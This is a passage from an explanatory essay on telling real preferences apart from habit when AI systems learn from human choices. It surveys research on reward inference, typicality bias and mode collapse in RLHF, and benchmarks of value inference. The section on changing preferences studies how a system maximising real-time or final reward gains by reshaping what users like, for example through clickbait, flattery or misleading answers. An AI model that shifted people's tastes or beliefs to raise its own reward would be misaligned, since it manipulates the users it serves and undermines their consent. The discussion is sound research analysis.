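A million more votes would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85, but they would not show how much of it comes from d and how much from h. The bottom row is the worst case for a developer, because without the habit the listener would usually choose wide sound. The explanations make different predictions only about listeners with a different history.

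### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule does not recover what people want. Their argument applies to behavior in general:

1. Describe a person by a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behavior. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases.
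2. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that further watching would add nothing.
3. Any reward function at all fits this behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the scores and simply produces what the person does.
4. To choose among the pairs, measure each one's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and prefer the shortest.
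5. Every pair that fits can generate the behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behavior, which puts them among the simplest.
6. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and making the planner reverse it back, leaves the behavior unchanged and takes only a few extra instructions. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

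One of the absurd pairs describes a listener who wants nothing and acts by rote. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't count against either pair. They are extreme versions of the two errors a designer can make with tape hiss, treating every liking as a habit or every liking as a value.

A wrong choice could lead to a large loss. If we assume nothing about the planner, then for anything a system does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

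Step 5 leaves a gap, because the sensible explanation might be even simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, since it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Physicists seem to face a similar problem, because a "law" that merely lists every event also fits all the observations, yet they make a lot of progress by preferring simple laws. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can accept any law that predicts them all, whereas a system that serves people must identify which part of their behavior to serve. The sign reversal in step 6 is also a problem, even if the conjecture is false.

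People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone would call that a bias, because they agree that the number has no bearing on what the goods are worth. People agree much less about whether hiss belongs in a recording.

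Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's rewards, beliefs and patience cannot all be worked out from behavior alone. A model can fit the behavior perfectly but get the rewards wrong, and it may then mispredict what the person would do if circumstances changed.

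### What other evidence can add

The invented listener could spend several weeks with wide-range sound, like one group of Kirk's students, and then repeat the test. Suppose her share of narrow choices falls from 70% to 50%, which is a log-odds of zero. If the new exposure only erased her old habit, then d is zero and her original preference was all habit. If it gave her an equally strong habit in favor of wide sound, then d − h is zero, so d and h were each about 0.42 and she has some liking for narrow sound apart from habit. A developer couldn't tell from the result alone which happened. Repeating the test every week would help the developer track the habit, but only on the assumption that d stayed the same. It might have changed if weeks of listening taught her to hear more in the wide-range version, as repeated viewing may have revealed the faults in Kinkade's paintings.

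An observer could also learn from her choices during those weeks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them, such as a moviegoer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best. In the simplest setting, the observer can just predict that the person's latest choice is the best one. But with that assumption alone, no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better that option is than the others. The observer can also estimate the sizes of the rewards, up to a fixed total, by assuming that the person chooses by a logistic rule and that the person's own estimates approach the true rewards.

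Both results hold only if the person has a fixed reward to discover. Kirk's two groups moved in opposite directions after different exposure, which suggests that listening can create a taste as well as reveal one. An observer who assumed a fixed reward would mistake the new habit for the discovery of an existing taste.

Part of d may instead come from masking, since a narrow range hides the faults of a poor loudspeaker. If the listener's share of narrow choices falls to 50% as soon as she hears a loudspeaker without distortion, masking could account for the whole 0.85. Olson's later tests give some support to this explanation. But inferring this from her choices assumes that her habit survives the change of equipment, and Kirk thought people's expectations were tied to particular sources. To check, the experimenter could use several unfamiliar loudspeakers, some with distortion and some without.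 If unfamiliarity had broken the habit, her preference for narrow sound should weaken on all of them.

Asking for reasons takes less work and helps the experimenter choose what to test next. If she calls the wide version harsh, for instance, the experimenter should check the loudspeaker. Her answers alone are weaker evidence, as the chocolate study showed. Franklin and colleagues note that people may misreport their preferences or respond to how a question is phrased.

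A person's reasoning can still distinguish motives that lead to the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She makes the same choice in both cases, but relies on different evidence. Similarly, a listener who asks when a recording was made before choosing a version is probably responding to its history as well as its sound. However, an observer must interpret the person's reasoning correctly.

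Subtracting h treats d as the value and h as an error, which is a normative assumption even if the developer has measured h exactly. Habit may change how pleasant the listener finds narrow sound, not just which version she picks, and in that case h is part of her enjoyment.

### Methods that correct for bias

Several papers from 2026 try to recover preferences from biased choices, and each depends on an assumption of this kind. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to choices that look biased. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference in reward by β, which represents how reliably choices follow rewards. Developers usually keep β constant. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower β as that probability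 rises.

They tested the method on questions that have a better and a worse answer. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method produced models that were less likely to prefer biased answers, even when these outnumbered correct ones three to one in the training data.

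Logic can't show which preference about sound is a bias, as it can for answers to the Linda question. Suppose 70 of 100 votes favor narrow sound and 30 favor wide, and the language model labels a liking for narrow sound as probably a bias. If it gives the narrow votes a β of 0.05 and the wide votes a β of 0.95, the best-fitting reward difference changes from 0.85 in favor of narrow sound to about 2.8 against it. The listeners haven't changed, so the reversal comes entirely from the language model's label. Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences which biases can obscure. That assumption is reasonable for a probability puzzle, but it is the point in dispute for a liking such as this one.

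Another approach is to offer people more options at once. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choices as the joint product of two systems of thought, one of which follows a deliberate ranking. In this model, researchers can isolate the deliberate ranking by combining choices between two options with choices among three, but not from choices between two alone. A developer could easily collect such data by adding a half-cleaned tape to the original and the fully cleaned one. The method works only if people choose as the model describes, and even then, habit may have shaped the deliberate ranking.

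Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can tell that a person is biased at all. In their model, the person keeps choosing among options that each turn out well with some unknown probability, and learns from the results. A biased person sometimes mistakes a bad result for a good one, or the reverse. If an option turns out well a fraction μ of the time, the person perceives a good result with probability

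ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

where u is the chance of seeing a good result as good and v is the chance of seeing a bad one as good. With u at 1 and v at 0.4, for instance, an option that satisfies the person half the time seems to satisfy them 70% of the time.

An unbiased person whose options actually succeeded at the rates the biased person perceives would choose each option with exactly the same probability. So no method that uses only the choices can tell the two people apart, even with unlimited data. This matters less when u is greater than v, because the biased person still ranks the options correctly. The observer can then learn which option is best, but not how good each one is.

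Confirmation bias does more damage. In this version, the more a person expects an option to be good, the more often they see its failures as successes. They can keep choosing a worse option forever, and in one simulation the biased person lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this bias by making the favored option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased person soon gives it up. In simulations, detection took 16 rounds when the observer could force the person to keep choosing the option, and 27 otherwise.

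They warn that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The test can also miss a bias that doesn't depend on the person's expectations. The model has a more basic limitation for tape hiss, because it concerns people who misjudge what happened to them, and someone who has come to enjoy hiss through habit really does enjoy it. Biechy and colleagues list habits among the influences on choice that their model omits.

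### What alignment papers assume about values

If choices can't supply the missing assumptions, developers need some account of what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for one in research on aligning AI with human values. They started with four influential papers, including the robot-clip study by Christiano and colleagues and the GPT-3 paper by Ouyang and colleagues. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, and kept 94 in which values were a central subject. Two members of the team scored each paper on a list of questions.

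They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. Yet 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles. A method that uses preferences this way cannot distinguish a preference someone would stand by from one they would give up.

The sample probably overstates how common this is in AI ethics as a whole, because the four starting papers all concern training models on human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The scores also vary in reliability. Smart and colleagues report about 85% overall agreement between scorers, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement was 86% on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles and 75% on whether it defined them.

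Agreement was only 51% on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treated them as fixed is weak. That 53% also includes papers that mentioned change without explaining it. But the standard methods use a single, fixed reward function, which causes a problem when a system can change what people like.

### When a system can change the preference

A system that attributes part of someone's behavior to habit may also have an incentive to change that person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximizing the reward it attributes to a person can gain by overriding their behavior if it models them as less than fully rational. A system that attributed a viewer's preference for 24 frames per second (fps) to habit alone might therefore try to end the habit.

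*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to analyze such cases. An ordinary model has states of the world, actions that change them, and one reward function. The paper's model adds the person's *cognitive state*, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge an action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. If no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designer must choose which of those functions count.

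The earlier model of frame rates can serve as an example. It gave these scores for how much a viewer enjoys a film:

| | Film at 24 fps | Film at 48 fps |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer used to 24 fps | 0 | −1 |
| Viewer used to 48 fps | −3 | 2 |

Let a streaming service choose the frame rate for ten films, and let the viewer, who starts out used to 24, get used to a new rate after one film. Without the service, the viewer would go on watching at 24. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which give these answers:

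| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The viewer's at the time of each film | 48 |
| Final reward | The viewer's after the last film, for all ten | 48 |
| Initial reward | The viewer's before the first film, for all ten | 24 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the viewer would have had without the service | 24 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The viewer's at the time of each film, but the service may not alter how the viewer's tastes would have developed | 24 |
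| Myopic reward | The viewer's at the time of each film, ignoring all later films | 24 |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever state the designer considers correct | Either |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible state, each of which must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | 24 |

Under real-time reward, showing everything at 48 fps loses 1 point on the first film and gains 2 on each of the other nine, for a total of 17, compared with 0 for staying at 24. The service scores higher by making the viewer easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if doing so raises the long-run average score. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks. Final reward encourages influence even more strongly, because the viewer's original opinion doesn't count at all.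 They liken it to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Initial reward protects the viewer's original taste, but the service would then show 24 fps forever, even to someone who had since come to like 48. It also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that used his initial scores would push him into poetry and keep him there. Myopic reward ignores the future, so a system using it may choose clickbait that pleases people now and loses their trust later.

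Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a rule that allows a system to influence a person only when every version of that person approves. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and "Pareto" means that the system must also pick a policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Here the viewer used to 24 fps would rate ten films at 48 fps as −10, so the service must leave the frame rate alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations the rule permits only inaction. It would also have stopped anyone from introducing wide-range sound to listeners who preferred their radios, however much those listeners might have enjoyed it a month later.

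### Weaning a viewer off 24 frames per second

The totals in this example depend on comparing the viewer's enjoyment before and after the change, but paired choices show only differences in reward within one state. If we subtract 4 from both scores of the viewer used to 48 fps, the scores become −7 and −2, and that viewer would make the same choices. But real-time reward for switching falls from 17 to −19, so the service should now leave the viewer at 24 fps. The same choices therefore support opposite policies. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it compares outcomes separately for each state, so the subtraction cancels out.

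Accurate scores would not be enough to separate a value from a habit either. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, after which he would want more conspiracy material, and an AI trainer that could nudge a tired woman into exercising, after which she would be glad of the nudges. Their model uses exactly the same numbers for both cases. Most people would object to the conspiracy material and many would welcome the exercise, so the difference must lie in something the model leaves out, such as whether the material is true or good for the person.

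A service might wean people off an old format for their benefit or for its own. It might introduce 48 fps because viewers will see more detail, or heavily compressed sound because it costs less to deliver. Either change could get good ratings once people are used to it, so a developer who wants to defend the change needs evidence of a benefit that doesn't depend on the new habit.

Whether a system counts as influencing someone also depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and admit that this is hard to establish in practice. If a viewer's new television already smooths motion by default, the viewer may develop a taste for smooth pictures when the streaming service does nothing. Under this definition, a service that preserves 24 fps would then count as changing the viewer's future tastes.

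The viewer may also have an opinion about having their preferences changed. Franklin and colleagues distinguish *meta-preferences*, which are about what one's preferences should be, from *preference-change preferences*, which are about how they form. A viewer might want to learn to enjoy 48 fps but object to a service that secretly raised the frame rate a little each week. Carroll and colleagues say their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, through the rewards for particular actions.

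A service could instead ask viewers whether they want to try a month at 48 fps, explain that their tastes may shift during the trial, and keep the 24 fps versions available. Asking again afterwards would obtain the viewer's consent both before and after any change in taste, which is close to what ParetoUD requires. A viewer who dislikes 48 fps today could agree to the trial out of curiosity, even though a model trained only on past choices would predict a refusal.

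## Measurements on language models and their preference data

Someone's choices alone can't show why they like the hiss in old recordings. Researchers can still check whether the judgments used to train language models favor familiar text. They can also show a model a person's past choices and see which part of the pattern it applies to a new case. Two studies from late 2025 took these approaches, but both used text, so their results apply to old sound and film only by analogy.

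### Do raters favor typical text?

A *base model* is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text, before any training on instructions or human preferences. It assigns a probability to any passage, and conventional passages usually get higher probabilities than odd ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used this probability to measure how typical a chatbot's reply is. They proposed that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to favor familiar-looking text apart from its quality. The idea comes from psychology, including the mere-exposure experiments and the theory that people like what they can process easily. As a formula, it is

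r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward that the ratings imply, r_true is the reply's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for the reply, and ε is noise. The weight α measures the bias. If α is zero, ratings depend only on quality. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good replies gets the higher reward.

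To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed replies of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether typicality predicted which reply people found more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

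The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. These estimates imply that when two replies differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one was preferred about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, between 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets. Most had no separate correctness ratings, so they counted how often the preferred reply was also the more typical one. Across five base models, this happened 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These counts can't separate typicality from quality, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the replies instead of people.

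### How training can magnify the bias

Zhang and colleagues put their formula for r into the standard RLHF rule from the earlier hiss example, with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model now written β instead of τ:

1. The trained model's probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β).
2. The typicality part of r contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β.
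3. The noise term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels.
4. The result is proportional to π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good replies, the factor for quality is the same, so only the exponent γ changes their shares. In this invented example, a base model gives three equally good replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Sharpening exponent γ | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
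|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% |

With an exponent of 6, users almost never see B or C, although both are as good as A. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, because the model's output collapses onto its most probable answer, the mode. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with five requests for a joke about coffee, which all produce the same pun.

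The measured α does not show that real sharpening is this strong. With α at 0.57, an exponent of 6 requires β to be 0.114. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the total log-probability of the reply. For a reply of N tokens, the average is the total divided by N, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(Nβ). At the same β, the exponent is still 6 for a one-token reply but only 1.05 for a 100-token reply. At 1.05, the three shares barely move, to about 61%, 30% and 9%. The derivation shows that any typicality bias sharpens the output, but the effect could be small for long replies.

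### Bias in the data or in the algorithm

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF distorts preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. The cause is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For two options, with β at 1, the trained model chooses A with probability

ref(A) × pref(A) / (ref(A) × pref(A) + ref(B) × pref(B))

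where ref is the starting model's share for each option and pref is the share of people who prefer it.

Suppose 70% of listeners prefer a hissy transfer of an old tape to a clean one, and the reward model learns this preference correctly. If the starting model produces each version half the time, the trained model produces the hissy version 70% of the time, as it should. But if the starting model learned from modern recordings and produces hiss only 1% of the time, the trained model produces it only 2.3% of the time.

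Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives an option no probability and training cannot bring it back. They found that two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, often put nearly all their probability on one of two replies. Differences in length may partly explain this, since every extra token lowers a reply's total probability.

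Xiao and colleagues propose a different training rule that rewards the model for spreading its probability over several replies, so that its choices match the proportions in the reward model. In their tests, the rule reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that if two replies earn equal rewards, standard training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as in the top row of the table. The penalty can therefore explain an inherited imbalance, where a rare style stays rare, but not sharpening, where equally rewarded replies become less evenly spread.

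Small differences in reward can do that. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The gap could come from typicality, length, or a random error in the reward model. Both explanations contribute, because the exponent depends on the ratio of α, which comes from the raters, to β, which the developer chooses. To find out how much the raters contribute, a researcher could train two models with the same algorithm, one on ordinary preference data and one on pairs in which both replies are equally typical. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting such biases in reward models to future work.

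The timing of the loss suggests that preference data are not the main cause in every model. Before preference training, developers usually have a model imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by the Tulu family of models at 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. So about 70% of the loss happened before the model learned from any preference pairs.

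*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three versions of the newer Olmo 3 model through their training. It measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes here are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
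|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The same methods had different effects depending on the data. Think learned to imitate answers from only two other AI models, and lost most of its diversity at that stage. Instruct learned from a wider mix and lost more during DPO. Raters' typicality bias could still have entered through the example answers, because the models that wrote them had already gone through their own post-training.

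Losing diversity doesn't always hurt users either, since some of what is lost is wrong answers. For stories, Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that the problem persists because single outputs look better and the sameness shows only across many. A developer who checks restored tapes one at a time might approve each one without noticing that different families' recordings now sound alike.

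*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that collapse can be avoided. It compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers do. On survey questions, answers from three of the four models tested matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After enough fine-tuning on real survey responses, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models' answers were initially more varied than people's, and fine-tuning reduced the variety. For an archive, the equivalent would be to train on the versions people keep, in proportion to how many keep each, instead of toward the version that wins most comparisons.

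### Familiar text or better text?

Zhang and colleagues attribute α to familiarity, but their data don't record what raters had read. The base model's probability reflects what is common in its training text and doesn't depend on how much of that text a rater has read. The results are therefore evidence that raters prefer typical text, which exposure may or may not have caused. An experiment like Kirk's could test whether exposure is the cause by having groups of raters read replies in different unusual styles for several weeks.

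Typical text may also be better. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organization, and a muddled sentence is harder to predict and to read. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to produce short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. To get less predictable stories from a small model, Zephyr, they either made its word choices more random or picked the least predictable of its ordinary stories. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which.

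Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5, all because their logic broke down. One described a river that hadn't existed for centuries as "missing" from a map that showed it. Only one of the more predictable stories scored that low. Nik Khah and Bahreini preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, but eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and they had picked four of the pairs for being extreme. Still, a rater who made the same choices would look biased toward typical text while only rejecting stories that made no sense.

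Length and agreement are other possible confounders. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that people tend to choose longer replies and replies that agree with what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust for either tendency. If either kind of reply also has a higher probability per token, part of α reflects people's preference for it.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment tested whether training also makes models prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of training. At each stage, the models wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable. OLMo-2's later stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a base model from the other family.

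Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the models which of two stories was better and found that training raised the probability of choosing the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. They also found that the preference for longer stories grew in some conditions. A model's writing can evidently narrow without a matching change in its judgment. This weakens the case that these models absorbed a strong typicality bias from their training, although a model's verdicts may differ from those of the reward model used to train it.

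### What a different prompt recovers

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the lost variety without retraining. In their method, *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks a model for several replies and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that even if a model favors the most typical response, the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set rather than one particular joke.

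Verbalized Sampling raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes to 1.6–2.1 times its level under an ordinary request. After DPO, the Tulu model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling and 23.8% without it. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, the share of valid answers that appeared rose from 10% to 67%, while the share of responses that were correct fell from 100% to 96%.

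Much of the improvement came from asking for a list. These are the diversity scores for three kinds of request:

| Task | One reply | Five replies | Five replies with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

For jokes, a plain list accounted for nearly 90% of the gain. Human raters saw the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of the jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

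Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones, and quality sometimes dropped in the smaller ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a related instruction on Zephyr, asking for a story with a probability under 10%. The stories were no less predictable than usual, perhaps because the model turned to melodramatic clichés such as apocalypses and hidden rooms. They asked for one story instead of a set, so this was not a direct test of Verbalized Sampling.

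*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they do. On questions where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls gave the same option.

A restoration system could use the same idea by offering several versions of a tape, from the untouched original to a fully cleaned file, instead of only the one it rates highest. This would keep a rare taste from disappearing just because it is rare, but it would not show which version someone values. Verbalized Sampling moves a model back toward the distribution of its training data, and what is common there depends on what people happened to publish. Hiss would be typical for a model trained mostly on recordings from 1978 and odd for one trained on recent recordings.

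### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model interprets one person's choices, whereas typicality bias concerns the combined judgments of many raters. Its example is a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to be family medicine specialists. An assistant could infer that the patient cares about understanding the options, or that the patient likes family medicine. The two inferences lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a surgeon.

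The benchmark builds such coincidences on purpose and then breaks them:

1. Each test uses two *deep values*, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, and two opposite *shallow preferences*, such as formal and informal language.
2. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 descriptions of choices by an invented user. The user always picks the option that combines, say, avoiding harm with formal language, over one that combines correcting errors with informal language.
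3. The model then predicts a new choice in which the pairs have swapped. One option avoids harm in informal language, and the other corrects errors in formal language.
4. If the model predicts the option that avoids harm, it has followed the value. If it predicts the formal one, it has followed the style.

Ashkinaze and colleagues drew eleven values from moral philosophy and psychology. They used GPT-4o to generate shallow preferences, and crowdworkers helped select 20 that seemed superficial, widely applicable and equally acceptable either way. The settings ranged from shopping to health care and law.

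The team analyzed 104,725 answers from nine models made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Individual models ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1-mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Larger models did slightly worse overall. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average gap was seven percentage points. Telling the models explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the overall figure to 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept returning to the surface features. The number of examples made almost no difference.

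The benchmark tests whether models follow the value or the style when both predict the user's choices equally well in the examples, as reward and habit did in the earlier hi-fi case. These models usually followed the style. The 30% figure is not an error rate, because following the style is also consistent with the examples.

It also has no human score for the same task. In one check, people predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of trials, but the researchers had told them which value the user put first. Language models also did well when told which values the options expressed. The hard part seems to be working out the value from the choices, and people might struggle with that too. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the score may not describe current systems.

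### A listener who always picks the old format

Suppose the woman with her grandfather's cassette has used an AI system on twenty tapes. Each time, she chose the hissy original over a clean version in which the software had damaged the voice. A better tool now lets the system offer either a clean file with the voice intact or a hissy file with the voice damaged. She will want the clean file if she cares about the voice, but she may want the hissy one if she cares about the hiss. A system that behaved like the nine models would recommend the hissy, damaged file about seven times in ten.

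The system would learn more from one choice between a clean and a hissy version that both keep the voice intact than from twenty more choices like those it already has. If it can create such a comparison, it should do so before settling on a rule about what she likes.

The small effect of instructions suggests that a developer can't fix the problem by telling a system to look for deeper values. The models did better when someone supplied the value, so the system could ask her what matters about the tapes and use the answer to choose the next comparison. The results on size suggest that a larger model won't necessarily guess her reasons correctly.

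Typicality bias could lead to the opposite mistake. A system trained on pooled ratings and mostly modern recordings might remove hiss for everyone, then infer from one user's history that she wants hiss on everything, including phone calls. Fixing one error would not fix the other, because the first comes from the pooled data and the second from how the model generalizes.

Ashkinaze and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a deep value is something people want to want on reflection, which is close to the definition of value used here. But their benchmark's labels also assume that aesthetic likings, such as a taste for certain colors, are shallow, and that doesn't suit every old format. For the YouTube creator who built his style on VHS-like grain, the look of the picture is part of what he cares about, and a model that followed the "shallow" feature would serve him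 well.

Some people choose old formats because they care about tradition, one of the eleven values in the benchmark. The models followed tradition more often than any other value, but only 51% of the time. Further analysis suggested that they were more likely to follow values they rated as unpopular and distinctive. If someone kept choosing film or vinyl out of respect for a craft, these models would have done about as well as chance at predicting whether that person would follow the craft or the surface style when the two conflicted.

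## Measurements on image and film models

The language models in the Deep Value Benchmark usually followed the surface style of a person's earlier choices. Image generators can make the opposite mistake by leaving out a style the user asked for because most raters dislike it. This mistake is easier to detect because the prompt states what the user wants.

### Asking for a bad picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested image generators with requests for pictures that deliberately break the usual rules. They took 300 captions from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, and for each one picked two to four visual qualities at random from a list of 12, such as lighting, color and clarity. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for features that earn a bad mark on those qualities, using descriptions from the guidelines for an existing set of image ratings.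 An ordinary street scene, for example, might become a dim one full of image noise.

Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, then scored both pictures against the original caption. Its scores usually run from about 0 to 15. These are the averages for four of the generators:

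| Generator | Picture from original caption | Picture from rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

A large drop suggests that the generator changed the look of the picture as asked. DanceFlux, which is Flux Dev trained further for general aesthetic appeal, made the highest-scoring pictures and hardly changed them when asked. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did. A language model judged the fit, and its judgments agreed closely with people's.

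Flux Krea's developers trained it toward their own team's taste instead of an average one, and it followed the rewritten prompts best of the four Flux versions tested. But they also started from a different version of Flux, so the narrower taste may not be the reason. Preference training also doesn't always make a generator worse at following prompts. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with the reward model PickScore scored higher on HPSv3 than its base model, with no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts.

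Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models. They gave each one a rewritten prompt and both pictures, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that fit the prompt better.

| Model | Trained on human preferences | Better-fitting picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
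| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

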